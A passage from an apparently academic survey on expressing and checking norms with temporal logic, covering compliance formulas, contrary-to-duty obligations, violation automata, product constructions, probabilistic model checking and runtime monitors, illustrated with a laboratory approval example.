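Suppose an organisation never has a court order. It collects personal and medical information at the same time, and at the next step destroys the personal information unread. N1 is true because *B* follows *A*, N2 because there is no court order, N3 because *A* happens, and N4 because *D* happens. By premise 4, the organisation has complied. But it never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed that it was illegal.

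Governatori accepts that the paradox discredits only one formalisation, and that someone could list the lawful runs and find formulas that describe them. The objection is that people would first have to work out which norms apply when, and so would do all the legal reasoning themselves. Governatori thinks dropping premise 3 would not help either, because LTL could then not represent permission, and permissions often determine which obligations are in force.

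### Describing compliance without an "ought"

*Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2016) rejects premise 3, and with it N2, because a permitted action may never happen. N3 is meant to ban collecting medical information (*D*) whenever collecting personal information (*A*) is banned, but it applies only if *A* never happens. An offender can therefore escape the ban on *D* by illegally doing *A* as well.

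In place of N1 to N4, they sort the runs directly:

- Fully compliant: G (*C* ∨ (¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*))
- Weakly compliant: F (¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G ((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F *B*) ∧ G (¬*C* → ¬*D*)
- Violating: F (¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F *B*)))

On a weakly compliant run, someone collects personal information illegally at least once but always makes amends, and never collects medical information illegally. Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. Governatori's example is a violating run, because *D* happens without *C*.

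None of these formulas means "*A* is forbidden". They are true or false of what happens, and a reader who did not know the act could not tell from them who owes what to whom. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this an implicit representation of a norm. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that itself means "obligatory", and they prove that no such operator exists. Suppose one did, and was true on exactly the runs that comply with the obligation. Its negation would have to mean "not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so the negation would be true on every run, including those where the operator is true. But a formula and its negation cannot both be true on the same run.

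Temporal logic has no "ought", as Governatori says, but checking a run does not require one, as Alechina and her co-authors say. The complaint about who does the legal reasoning still has force. A person had to work out that *D* is legal only with a court order, because *D* depends on permission for *A*, which depends on *C*. The formulas contain only the result of that reasoning.

A program can do some of the translation. Neufeld and colleagues go through every possible set of facts and use a theorem prover to check whether a state with those facts would break a norm. The prover works in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation in which one rule can override another. A temporal formula then rules out the states that would break a norm. With 20 facts, the program has over a million sets to check, but it has to check them only once.

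The method is less reliable for norms about actions, because it describes an action by the states before and after it. In one of the paper's examples, a merchant who already carries wood must not cut more from trees. The resulting formula also forbids the merchant from walking from a tree into a neighbouring cell where cut wood already lies. Including the agent's action in each letter, as in the laboratory, avoids this mistake.

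### Anderson's reduction

The implicit approach has a precedent in Alan Ross Anderson's reduction of obligation to violation, published in 1958. The reduction translates "φ is obligatory" as □(¬φ → *v*), where □ means "necessarily" and *v* stands for a violation or the sanction it brings.

*Normative Multi-Agent Systems* describes a computational version, using a library as an example. One rule classifies a late book as a violation, and another attaches a fine to that violation. Like the first rule, a violation specification classifies something as a violation, but its condition can cover a whole history instead of a single state. The accepting state of its automaton corresponds to *v*. Neufeld and colleagues cite Anderson as the inspiration for their violation specifications, to which they attach numerical penalties.

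Anderson's definition does not specify whether all norms share one *v* or each has its own. The choice makes a large difference for several kinds of norm.

### Norms that never come into force

A laboratory that runs no experiments satisfies G (experiment → hood). Neufeld and colleagues prove more generally that the automaton for a conditional norm's compliance formula stays in accepting states as long as the norm's trigger never occurs. This verdict is correct, because nobody has broken the norm, but it becomes a problem when someone treats acceptance as an achievement. For example, an agent rewarded for every step at which the automaton accepts can collect rewards without doing anything relevant to the norm.

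The violation specification is false on a run with no experiments, so a system that reacts only to violations does not reward inactivity. The specification is also false on a run where experiments take place every day with the hood on. To distinguish the two runs, an inspector needs a second formula, F experiment, which checks whether the norm ever applied.

### Contrary-to-duty obligations

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when someone violates another obligation. The standard example is the "gentle murder" puzzle: one must not kill, but if one kills, one must do so gently. Joining the two compliance formulas gives

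G ¬kill ∧ G (kill → gently).

This formula is equivalent to G ¬kill alone. If nobody ever kills, the second part is automatically true, and if somebody does, the whole formula is false even if the killing was gentle. The secondary obligation therefore adds nothing. A weaker formula that accepts a violation of the first norm when the agent obeys the second reduces to G (kill → gently), which drops the primary obligation and permits any number of killings as long as each is gentle.

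Neufeld and colleagues show both failures with a simulated merchant who carries goods to a market past two dangerous areas. The merchant should stay out of danger but, once in danger, should hand over the goods instead of fighting. Every route to the market passes through the first area, so under the joint formula the merchant cannot leave home without a violation. Under the weaker formula, the best route goes through both areas, although the merchant could avoid the second.

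The remedy is to give each norm its own violation specification, automaton and *v*. A brutal killing then breaks two norms, while a gentle one breaks only one. When each norm had a separate penalty, the merchant in the restraining-bolt experiments by Neufeld and colleagues handed over the goods in the area it could not avoid and went around the other area.

Some secondary obligations do make up for the violation, as destroying the data does in Governatori's privacy act. De Giacomo and colleagues express these with formulas that refer to the status of other formulas. Their basic pattern requires ψ to hold if a trace has permanently violated φ, so that no continuation can satisfy φ. In their example, a conference participant must not both collect a ticket and cancel the registration, and anyone who does both must return the ticket. The basic pattern is met even if the participant satisfied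 ψ before the violation, so a second version requires ψ to hold afterwards. Before choosing a formula, the designer must determine whether, under the norm, returning the ticket makes up for the violation or only limits the damage.

An obligation can also be written in a logic that keeps an operator for "ought". *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order next. The method finds the successor states in which the agent has violated the primary obligation and checks the secondary obligation from those states.

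### Permissions as exceptions

Let a norm require α whenever β₁ holds, and let a permission lift this requirement when β₂ holds as well. LTL has no mechanism by which one formula overrides another, so the simplest solution is to move the exception into the condition:

G ((β₁ ∧ ¬β₂) → α)

This is accurate, but whoever adds an exception must find and rewrite the original norm. With many norms and exceptions to exceptions, that becomes tedious.

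Neufeld and colleagues leave the norm unchanged and add an exception specification, F (β₁ ∧ β₂ ∧ ¬α). In one version of the merchant's world, cutting wood is a violation, but a merchant with no wood may cut some. When it does, both specifications become true at the same step, and an equal credit cancels the penalty. A system that only counts violations would likewise have to subtract the exceptions.

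The cancellation works only if both automata can react more than once. Suppose the merchant cuts one tree with permission and then another without it. If accepting states are absorbing, both automata reach one at the first tree and stay there, so neither can react to the second.

### Repeated violations

The same difficulty affects every violation specification, because each one begins with "eventually" and stays true once it becomes true. Its automaton therefore cannot count violations, like the earlier approval acceptor. An agent that responds to penalties would then face no further penalty after its first violation. Neufeld and colleagues note that without a remedy, their merchant would have entered the second dangerous area, since it had already broken the norm in the first.

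In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) reset the automaton after each violation so that the agent does not keep being penalised for a violation it has put right, and so that the system can still detect the next one. The automaton returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations, and to the state it was in just before the violation for maintenance obligations.

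The door norm shows why the two cases differ. Someone may open the door after an alarm, shut it and open it again before the all-clear. If the automaton returned to its initial state after the first opening, it would miss the second opening because it would be waiting for a new alarm. Returning to the previous state keeps the obligation in force.

In the filing norm, the automaton returns to *idle* if an audit occurs before the agent has filed its results. The agent is penalised once and no longer has to file the old results. If the laboratory wants each further audit to count as another violation until the agent files, the automaton should return to *due* instead, even though this is an achievement obligation. In both versions, three unfiled experiments at one audit count as a single violation.

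Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, build the reset into the transition function. A transition that would enter the accepting state registers a violation and goes directly to the reset state. The automaton is in effect a Mealy machine that outputs "violation" or nothing at each step. Its state keeps no record of past violations, so a system that must track whether the agent has ever broken the norm has to store that separately.

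Resetting the automaton makes it count violating steps rather than episodes, as with the norm about failed logins. If the hood stays off for ten steps of one experiment, the automaton for the punctual norm reports ten violations unless it has an extra state for an ongoing violation.

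## Combining the agents' behaviour with the norm's state

An acceptor can be used to check any trace against a norm, but it doesn't specify which traces the agents can produce. To find out whether an agent could break the norm, or how likely that is, a checker must combine the automaton with a model of the environment.

The environment model alone cannot show whether the norm was violated, because compliant and violating histories can end in the same state. *Reasoning about Normative Update* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2013) therefore unfolds the environment into a tree in which every node has exactly one history. This tree is infinite even for the three-state laboratory. The finite alternative is the product, whose states each pair an environment state with a norm state. It merges all histories that end in the same environment state and leave the norm in the same state.

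### Recording violations or deleting them

Take an environment with initial state *s0* and label function λ, and an acceptor with initial state *q0* and transition function Δ. The recording product has these parts:

- Its states are the pairs (*s*, *q*).
- Its initial pair is (*s0*, Δ(*q0*, λ(*s0*))), so the automaton has already read the label of the initial state.
- If an action takes the environment from *s* to *s′*, it takes the product from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, Δ(*q*, λ(*s′*))).

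When there are several agents, each action is a joint action. If the norm concerns actions, each letter includes the action as well as the label. The acceptor has exactly one next state for each current state and letter, so every run of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product. An agent that can disobey the norm in the environment can therefore also disobey it in the product, and the norm state records the violation.

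Huang and colleagues define a different product, which deletes illegal transitions. It has a transition from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*) only if *q′* is the norm's next state and some joint action that the norm allows in (*s*, *q*) leads from *s* to *s′*. Every remaining run complies with the norm, so this product needs no "violated" state. It describes either a regimented system or one whose agents always obey the norm.

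Confusing the two products can give false reassurance. If a designer uses the deleting product to check whether an agent can carry out an unapproved experiment, the result is always no, because the construction has removed every run in which that happens. Judging agents who can disobey requires the recording product.

One system can use both methods. In *Reasoning about Normative Update*, violating an ordinary norm adds a sanction to the facts of the violating state, while violating a regimented norm removes the whole run. For example, a laboratory could prevent unapproved experiments and fine people for late reports.

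### The approval norm in the laboratory

The laboratory has three environment states and the approval acceptor has three norm states, which gives nine pairs. The table shows the fewest actions needed to reach each pair from the initial pair, (*desk*, *q0*).

| Norm state | *desk* | *committee* | *bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q0* (no approval yet) | 0 | unreachable | unreachable |
| *q1* (approved) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
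| *q2* (violated) | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Seven pairs are reachable. The agent cannot be at the committee in *q0*, because the acceptor reads "approved" when the agent arrives and the acceptor moves to *q1*. The agent also cannot be at the bench in *q0*, because an agent that arrives there without approval has already violated the norm.

Here are a compliant run and a violating one:

| Step | Action | Compliant run | Action | Violating run |
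|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (*desk*, *q0*) | | (*desk*, *q0*) |
| 1 | *submit* | (*committee*, *q1*) | *start* | (*bench*, *q2*) |
| 2 | *return* | (*desk*, *q1*) | *return* | (*desk*, *q2*) |
| 3 | *start* | (*bench*, *q1*) | *submit* | (*committee*, *q2*) |
| 4 | *return* | (*desk*, *q1*) | *return* | (*desk*, *q2*) |

Both agents end at the desk after one experiment and one approval. The environment state is the same for both, but the norm state shows that the second agent's experiment and approval came in the wrong order.

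The deleting product uses the two-state version of the norm, which bans *start* in *q0*. From (*desk*, *q0*) the agent can only wait or submit. The reachable pairs are (*desk*, *q0*) and the three pairs with *q1*. These are exactly the compliant pairs of the recording product.

The transitions in Huang and colleagues' product are not labelled with actions, which matters for norms against attempts. Banning *start* at the committee does not remove the transition, because *wait* still produces it.

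### When the norm changes state

In the products above, the norm's next state depends on the environment state the system has just entered. Alechina and colleagues instead update the norm from the environment state the system is about to leave. With the same transition table, the norm's state then changes one step later, as the following run shows.

| Step | Environment state | Norm state, updated from the new state | Norm state, updated from the current state |
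|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *desk* | *q0* | *q0* |
| 1 (after *start*) | *bench* | *q2* | *q0* |
| 2 (after *return*) | *desk* | *q2* | *q2* |

Under the current-state convention, all nine pairs are reachable, including (*bench*, *q0*). A recorded run that stops at the bench therefore looks compliant unless the checker reads one more letter before giving a verdict.

The delay can also let an agent do something forbidden. Suppose the ban on *start* depends only on the norm state, and the committee withdraws its approval while the agent is at the desk. If the norm reads new states, the ban applies at once. If it reads current states, the norm is still in *q1* and the agent can start one more experiment.

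The designer can remove the delay by making the set of illegal actions depend on the current facts, as the Mealy machine for the approval norm does. When the norm is in state *q* and reads letter *x*, it then bans the actions that the other convention would ban in the state that follows *q* on *x*.

The conventions also treat the initial environment state differently. Huang and colleagues' norm starts in *q0* without reading that state, so if the agent began at the committee, the norm would not register the approval unless the agent stayed there for another step or came back. Under the current-state convention, the norm would register the approval one step late. A norm that switches at every step whatever happens, such as the traffic light, behaves the same under these two conventions. But in the recording product, it would also switch on the initial label, so it would begin in its second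 state and stay one step ahead.

### Checking one recorded run

To check a recorded run, a program starts in the norm's initial state and looks up the next state for each letter. A run of *n* steps with *k* norms takes *n* × *k* lookups, so checking a million-step log against 20 norms takes 20 million. The program stores only the current state of each norm. It doesn't need the product or a model of the environment, because the log records what the agents did.

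With 30 facts, there are more than a billion possible letters, too many to give each one a column in the table. Programs therefore store a condition for each transition, such as "contains 'audit' but not 'filed'", and evaluate it on each letter.

The last norm state gives the verdict for a run that has ended, but while a run continues, a later event may change the verdict.

### Checking every possible run

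Whether any run could violate the norm is a question about the environment, and here the checker needs the recording product. For a safety norm, it searches for a reachable pair whose norm state is "violated". It begins with the initial pair, adds every pair that one action can reach, then every new pair that one more action can reach, and stops when a round adds nothing. In the laboratory, the rounds add two pairs each time until all seven are present:

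- Round 1 adds (*committee*, *q1*) and (*bench*, *q2*).
- Round 2 adds (*desk*, *q1*) and (*desk*, *q2*).
- Round 3 adds (*bench*, *q1*) and (*committee*, *q2*).

The search finds a violation in the first round, and the path to it, a single *start*, is a shortest violating run. If it had found none, no run of the model would violate the norm, even though the model has infinitely many runs. The search takes time proportional to the number of reachable pairs and transitions.

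The automaton for this search need not be deterministic. The checker looks for a run that ends in a violation under some series of choices by the automaton, so it can treat those choices like the agents' actions. Using a nondeterministic automaton avoids the second exponential blow-up in the translation from formulas. For LTL, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives a resulting complexity that is linear in the size of the environment and exponential in the length of the formula.

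Liveness norms need a different search because no finite history can violate them. Suppose every experiment must eventually lead to a report, which the agent can file by going from the desk to an archive. The automaton moves to *due* on "experiment" and back to *idle* on "report". A run violates the norm if it eventually stays in *due* forever. Because the product is finite, such a run must repeat a pair while in *due*, so the product contains a reachable cycle on which every norm state is *due*. Conversely, an agent that follows such a cycle forever violates the norm. The checker therefore discards the *idle* pairs and looks for a cycle among the remaining reachable pairs, again in time proportional to the size of the product. In this example it finds one, because the agent can wait at the desk forever with a report due.

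For other norms over infinite runs, staying in one norm state may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. A parity automaton covers the general case by giving each state a number. Whether a run complies depends on whether the smallest number that recurs forever is odd or even, so the checker looks for a cycle whose smallest number has the wrong parity.

A designer may object that nobody waits at a desk forever. The usual response is to add a fairness assumption, which makes the checker ignore certain runs, such as those where an agent has infinitely many chances to do something and never does it. The verdict is then reliable only if the assumption holds. In this case, assuming that the agent will eventually take its chance to file already answers the question being checked.

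The same product can show whether agents can comply with the norm and still do their work. *Reasoning about Normative Update* examines whether an agent can reach a desirable state without sanctions, and whether it can reach an undesirable one without incurring more than a given set of sanctions. In the laboratory, (*bench*, *q1*) is reachable, so an agent can run an experiment without breaking the norm.

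### How probable a violation is

If the agent behaves randomly with known probabilities, the product is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each move of the product has the same probability as the corresponding move of the environment. The automaton must be deterministic, because a nondeterministic one could have several possible next states, and it would be unclear which one the probability applies to.

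Suppose that at the desk the agent waits with probability 0.7, submits a proposal with probability 0.2 and starts an experiment with probability 0.1. It always returns immediately from the committee and the bench. Let *p* be the probability that it ever violates the norm from (*desk*, *q0*). If it waits, it faces the same prospects again. If it submits, it gets permanent approval and can no longer violate the norm. If it starts, it violates the norm at once. So

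*p* = 0.7*p* + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,

which gives *p* = 1/3. The probability of a violation within the first five steps is 0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵)/0.3, or about 28%. A model without norm states could not produce these figures. It would show only that the agent reaches the bench sooner or later with probability 1.

In general, the probability is 1 for pairs in which a violation has occurred and 0 for pairs from which none is reachable. For every other pair, it is the average of the probabilities for the next pairs, weighted by how likely each one is. This gives one linear equation per pair. The checker must first search the product for the pairs with probability 0, because the equations alone do not determine their values. For example, the three pairs with *q1* lead only to one another, so any common value would satisfy their equations.

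Solving *n* such equations by elimination takes time proportional to *n*³, so for large products, programs usually approximate the solution by repeating the averaging step. They can also simulate runs and count the violations. With 1,000 runs, the estimate for our agent would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. But a violation with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in the sample.

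For liveness norms, the probability of violation can be zero even though violating runs exist. An agent that files its report with probability 0.1 whenever it is at the desk will eventually file it with probability 1. The search for cycles still finds the run on which the agent waits forever, but that run has probability zero. With probability 1, a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of pairs that it never leaves, and it keeps visiting every pair in that group. The violation probability is therefore the probability of entering such a group in which the norm state is always *due*.

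These calculations assume that the agent's choices depend only on the current pair. If they also depend on, say, how many proposals the committee has rejected, the model needs that count as well. And if the agent's choices are unknown and only the environment is random, the checker can compute the highest possible probability by taking the maximum over the agent's actions instead of an average. (Reinforcement learning uses a similar product, with rewards and penalties attached.)

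### Several norms

With *k* norms, a state of the product consists of an environment state and one state for each norm. Alechina and colleagues call this combined state a configuration, and all its parts transition together. They also note that *k* norms are equivalent to one large norm whose states are the combinations of the individual norms' states.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of norms. If a laboratory has 20 procedures, each with its own three-state approval acceptor, there are 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) combinations for every environment state. If the designer only wants to know whether any norm has been broken, they can merge all combinations that contain a violation into a single state. Each norm then has two remaining non-violating states, which leaves 2²⁰ + 1 (about a million) combinations.

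Checking the norms one at a time takes much less computation than checking them together. A run violates the set of norms exactly when it violates at least one of them, so the checker can use 20 small products, each with three norm states per environment state. The checker can also skip combinations that no run reaches. There can be many of these, because norms that respond to the same events often change state together.

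Some questions do require considering all the norms at once. An agent may be able to finish its work while respecting any one norm but not all of them together. *Reasoning about Normative Update* shows that questions about what agents can achieve within a limit on sanctions are PSPACE-complete. A checker can answer them with a moderate amount of memory, because it need not store all the combinations, but probably not in a moderate amount of time. The proof encodes a logical puzzle in which players take turns choosing truth values for variables. For each variable, one norm forbids choosing "false" after "true" and another forbids the reverse. Each pair of norms records the choice for one variable, so together the pairs record a whole assignment of truth values.

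### Whose violation it is

With two agents in the laboratory, the label {experiment} shows that an agent is experimenting, but not which one. The letters must therefore name the agents. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* describes formulas with facts of the form *done*(*a*, *i*), which means that agent *i* has just performed action *a*. A designer can then run a separate copy of the acceptor for each agent, and if copy *i* reaches *q2*, agent *i* has broken the norm. The designer must also decide whether one agent's approval covers all of them. If it does, every copy moves to *q1* when any agent's proposal succeeds.

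Separate copies make the product grow exponentially with the number of agents. One agent has seven reachable pairs, so ten agents who move independently have 7¹⁰, or about 280 million, combinations. The checker can examine each agent separately if the agents do not affect one another, but not if they compete for a single bench.

The agent that acts at the moment of the violation is not always the one at fault. If a norm requires results to be on file before the next audit and they are missing, the auditor's arrival completes the violation, but the agent that failed to file them is at fault. An obligation therefore has to specify which agent must fulfil it.

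Other violations are due to a joint action. A natural test for blame is to change one agent's action, keep everyone else's the same, and see whether the violation disappears. By this test, both drivers are to blame for the crash at the crossroads. But suppose ten people step into an empty elevator with a limit of eight. If any one had stayed outside, there would still have been nine, so by the same test nobody is to blame. Obligations on groups raise the same problem. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* mentions a rule that two nurses must be on duty during a particular shift. If neither turns up, each can say that coming in alone would not have met the requirement.

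A designer can avoid this by replacing the group norm with individual ones, such as the traffic light at the crossroads or a rota that names the nurses for each shift. Individual norms are less flexible, because a nurse who misses a shift breaks the norm even if a colleague steps in.

### When no action is legal

Suppose that one norm forbids leaving the bench while an experiment is running, and another forbids staying there after a fire alarm. If the alarm sounds during an experiment, the first norm makes *return* illegal, which is the only action that takes the agent away from the bench, and the second makes every other action illegal. Huang and colleagues require a norm to leave at least one joint action legal. Each of these norms does so by itself, but together they leave no joint action legal.

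In the deleting product, the agent has then reached a pair with no outgoing transitions. A checker that considers only infinite runs ignores every run that passes through this pair. It may then report that all runs are safe because it has left out those in which a fire starts during an experiment. If no infinite runs remain, it will confirm any claim about "all runs". *Reasoning about Normative Update* rules out this extreme case by assuming that regimentation leaves at least one run, but runs with a fire can still disappear.

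The recording product has no such dead end because it deletes nothing. Whatever the agent does after the alarm breaks one of the norms, and the product records which one. A designer can also check for such conflicts in advance by looking for reachable pairs in which no norm has yet been broken but every available action breaks one.

*Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* includes an action, *noop* ("do nothing"), that is always legal. This prevents deadlock because each agent has at least one legal action, however many norms the designer combines.

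This solution assumes that doing nothing is always possible and acceptable, but a driver on a motorway cannot do nothing without consequences. It also prevents any norm from requiring an agent to act at a particular step, because that would make *noop* illegal. In our example, the second norm can no longer forbid the agent from remaining at the bench by doing nothing, so the agent may legally stay there during the fire. The solution removes the conflict only by always allowing agents to do nothing, regardless of which norm matters more. A duty to act then has to be a norm that agents can violate, with a sanction for those who do nothing.

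In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) use a different rule in their logic for granting and revoking actions. If a revocation would leave an agent with no actions in some state, the agent keeps all the actions it had there. Applied to both bans at once, this rule would cancel both, and the agent at the bench could do anything. Applied to one ban after the other, it would keep the first and cancel the second, so whether the agent had to stay at the bench or leave it would depend on the order in which the designer introduced the norms. Galimullin and colleagues mention removing only some of the actions, which would require ranking the actions to decide which to remove.

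### Tools

Model checkers have been available for this work for some time. In *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2009), Astefanoaei, Dastani and colleagues used Maude's LTL model checker to test whether systems enforced and regimented their norms correctly. Galimullin and colleagues name MCMAS, STV and VITAMIN as current tools for multi-agent systems. *VITAMIN* (2024) describes a graphical interface in which the user uploads a model, enters a formula and gets a verdict. As of October 2025, VITAMIN was still a prototype but supported 12 logics, according to *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models* (2025).

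A designer can build the recording product in MCMAS by adding the norm as an extra agent whose local state is the norm state. The tool then checks whether "violated" is reachable and can produce a run that leads there. MCMAS also lets users divide an agent's local states into correct and faulty ones. This division depends only on the current state, so a norm about the past still needs the extra agent, with "violated" as its faulty state. An agent in MCMAS updates its state from the current states and actions, so a norm agent that reads facts will react one step late unless the designer accounts for the delay.

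ATL\*AS (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) builds the product itself. It is designed mainly for questions about what groups of agents can achieve, but a formula with an empty group states what holds on every run. The logic has no past operators, so the approval norm becomes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ ¬(¬approved U experiment). The tool translates the part after the brackets into an automaton and combines it with the environment, using the new-state convention and reading the initial label. For finite runs, it gives a verdict only in states the user has marked as final, so it misses a violation if the agent never reaches such a state. Marking every state as final prevents this.

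Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli also measured how well such checks scale. On a benchmark with counters, a version that listed every state took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states. A version that represents whole sets of states by compact diagrams handled more than three million in under an hour and a half. Long formulas caused failures in much smaller environments. With a formula of 19 nested parts and an environment of only about 1,000 states, every program they tried to translate the formula into an automaton ran out of resources. Checks over infinite runs were often several orders of magnitude slower.

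To find the probability that agents violate a norm, a designer can use a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM, which translates an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton, builds the product of that automaton and the model of the agents' behaviour, and computes the probability from the product.

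## Judging and preventing violations while a run is under way

While a run is under way, whether it complies with a norm may depend on what the agents do next. If nobody has approved or started an experiment, the run complies with the approval norm so far, but the next action could violate it.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, therefore define three verdicts on a history:

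- Violated: every continuation breaks the norm.
- Satisfied: no continuation breaks the norm.
- Undecided: some continuations break the norm and others do not.

Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that no later observation can change a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied", so a monitor can stop once it reaches either.

A monitor can give a final verdict before the forbidden event occurs. Suppose one norm requires a door to be open one step after an alarm, and another requires it to stay shut at all times. A monitor that checks both norms together outputs "violated" at the alarm, while the door is still shut, because any next step will break one of them.

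Bauer and colleagues count every infinite sequence of letters as a continuation, whether or not the system can produce it, so their monitor needs no model of the environment. Bollig also describes monitors that use a model and consider only the continuations it allows. These monitors can therefore reach a verdict in more cases. If the laboratory burns down while a report is due, a monitor without a model leaves the case undecided. A monitor whose model rules out filing after a fire outputs "violated" at once, though this verdict depends on the model being accurate.

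### Building the monitor from two automata

The construction uses Büchi automata, which read infinite traces. A Büchi automaton accepts a trace if, under some series of choices, it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Bauer and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Translate the norm's compliance formula φ into one Büchi automaton and its negation ¬φ into another.
2. In each automaton, discard the states from which it cannot accept any infinite trace.
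3. Run what remains of each automaton on the history, keeping track of all the states it could be in. The first automaton has a possible state exactly when some continuation complies, and the second exactly when some continuation violates the norm.
4. Combine the two. If the first automaton has no possible state left, the verdict is "violated". If the second has none left, it is "satisfied". If both have one, it is "undecided".

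The two automata can't both run out of states, since every continuation makes either φ or ¬φ true.

For the approval norm, φ is ¬((¬approved) U experiment). Its automaton has the states *q0* and *q1* of the earlier acceptor, but it has no next state from *q0* on a letter that contains "experiment". The automaton for ¬φ starts in *r0* and stays there on the empty letter. It has no next state from *r0* on {approved}. A letter that contains "experiment" takes it to *r1*, where it remains.

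| What came first | Automaton for φ | Automaton for ¬φ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither approval nor an experiment yet | *q0* | *r0* | undecided |
| approval | *q1* | none | satisfied |
| an experiment | none | *r1* | violated |

The acceptor treated *q0* and *q1* alike, since both meant that the agent had complied so far. The monitor separates them because the agent can still break the norm in *q0* but not in *q1*. Bauer and colleagues obtain a monitor of the same shape for the rule that a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising.

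Bauer and colleagues tested the construction on a published collection of specifications from real projects. For the 54 formulas that could ever receive a final verdict, the number of monitor states was in the same range as the length of the formula, far below the double-exponential worst case. A finished monitor runs quickly. In *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022), an implementation of a similar construction took about a microsecond per event.

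### A safety norm, a deadline and a liveness norm

The monitor can reach either final verdict on the approval norm only because approval is permanent. If the committee can withdraw approval, the agent can always lose it and then start an experiment, so the monitor can output "violated" but never "satisfied". The same is true of most safety norms about continuing conduct.

Now suppose that every experiment must lead to a report within three steps. The monitor needs a countdown:

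- *idle*: no report is due. A letter that contains "experiment" but not "report" leads to *3 left*.
- *3 left*, *2 left* and *1 left*: a letter that contains "report" leads to *idle*. Any other letter takes the countdown one step further, and from *1 left* it leads to *violated*.
- *violated*: every letter leads back to this state.

The countdown tracks the oldest experiment without a report, and one report covers all the experiments before it. The verdict is "undecided" in every state except *violated*. Even in *idle* the monitor cannot output "satisfied", because another experiment may follow. A deadline of thirty steps would need 32 states.

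Without a deadline, the norm is G (experiment → F report). After any history, the agent can still comply by filing a report and never experimenting again, or violate the norm by running an experiment and never filing a report. The Büchi automata for the norm and its negation can therefore each accept some continuation of any history. Merging equivalent states leaves a monitor with one state, whose verdict is "undecided".

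| Norm | Can be "violated" | Can be "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| No experiment before approval, which is permanent | yes | yes |
| No experiment without approval, which can lapse | yes | no |
| A report within three steps of every experiment | yes | no |
| The agent must register at some point | no | yes |
| Every experiment eventually leads to a report | no | no |

### Norms that never receive a final verdict

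Many other norms are like the one in the last row. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, give the same argument for the rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged. The argument also applies to a norm that inspections must recur forever (GF inspection) and to one that the door must at some point shut for good (FG shut). People often write such rules. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the collection that Bauer and colleagues used, 43 produced a monitor that is always undecided.

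For other norms, a final verdict is possible after some histories but not after others. Suppose a norm requires an inspection either at the second step or infinitely often. An inspection at the second step satisfies the norm. Without one, the monitor can never reach a verdict, whatever happens later. Bauer and colleagues call a history "ugly" if no finite continuation leads to a final verdict, and they call a norm monitorable if it has no ugly histories. While a monitorable norm is still undecided, further monitoring may therefore produce a verdict.

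All safety norms are monitorable. After any history, if no continuation breaks the norm, the verdict is already "satisfied". If some continuation does break it, a finite part of that continuation is enough to prove the violation. Combining two monitorable norms gives another monitorable norm, so a designer can check the members of a finite list separately. Amjad and colleagues show that this does not hold for infinite lists. "At least *n* inspections" is monitorable for every number *n*, but all these norms together require infinitely many inspections, and that requirement is not monitorable.

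A run can violate a monitorable norm without any monitor ever reporting it. The following duty roster adapts an abstract example from Bauer and colleagues. Either an inspector must eventually arrive, with a senior or junior researcher present at every step until then, or a senior must be present forever. If a junior is always there alone and no inspector ever comes, the run violates the norm, but the monitor stays undecided forever because an inspector could still arrive at any step. If a senior is always there instead, the run complies, and the monitor still stays undecided.

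Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, therefore use a stricter definition, which requires a monitor to detect either every violation of the norm or every satisfaction of it. Norms whose every violation can be detected are, by definition, safety norms.

Amara and colleagues also give a test that looks only at the formula. It uses metric temporal logic, which can attach a time limit to "until". One writes the formula with "until" as its only temporal operator and counts the negations in front of each "until" that has no time limit. If all the counts are odd, a monitor can detect every violation. If all are even, it can detect every satisfaction. The rule about requests and acknowledgements becomes

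¬(true U (request ∧ ¬(true U acknowledged))).

One negation applies to the first "until" and two apply to the second, so the test guarantees neither. If the second "until" has a limit of five time units, only the first one counts, and a monitor can detect every violation. In this logic, time is a real number instead of a count of steps, and no program can always give the verdict as early as possible. The monitors of Amara and colleagues eventually give it, but sometimes later than necessary.

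For ordinary LTL, a program can decide whether a formula is monitorable by building the monitor and checking that every state can reach a final verdict. The exact difficulty of this problem is unknown. *A Note on Monitors and Büchi automata* (2015) places it between PSPACE (polynomial memory) and EXPSPACE (exponential memory).

A permanently undecided monitor can still be useful if its designer splits "undecided" into finer verdicts. Bauer and colleagues mention a semantics with four verdicts for this purpose. They can show, for instance, whether the run would comply if it stopped now, which distinguishes a laboratory with an outstanding report from one with no reports outstanding.

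### Guards

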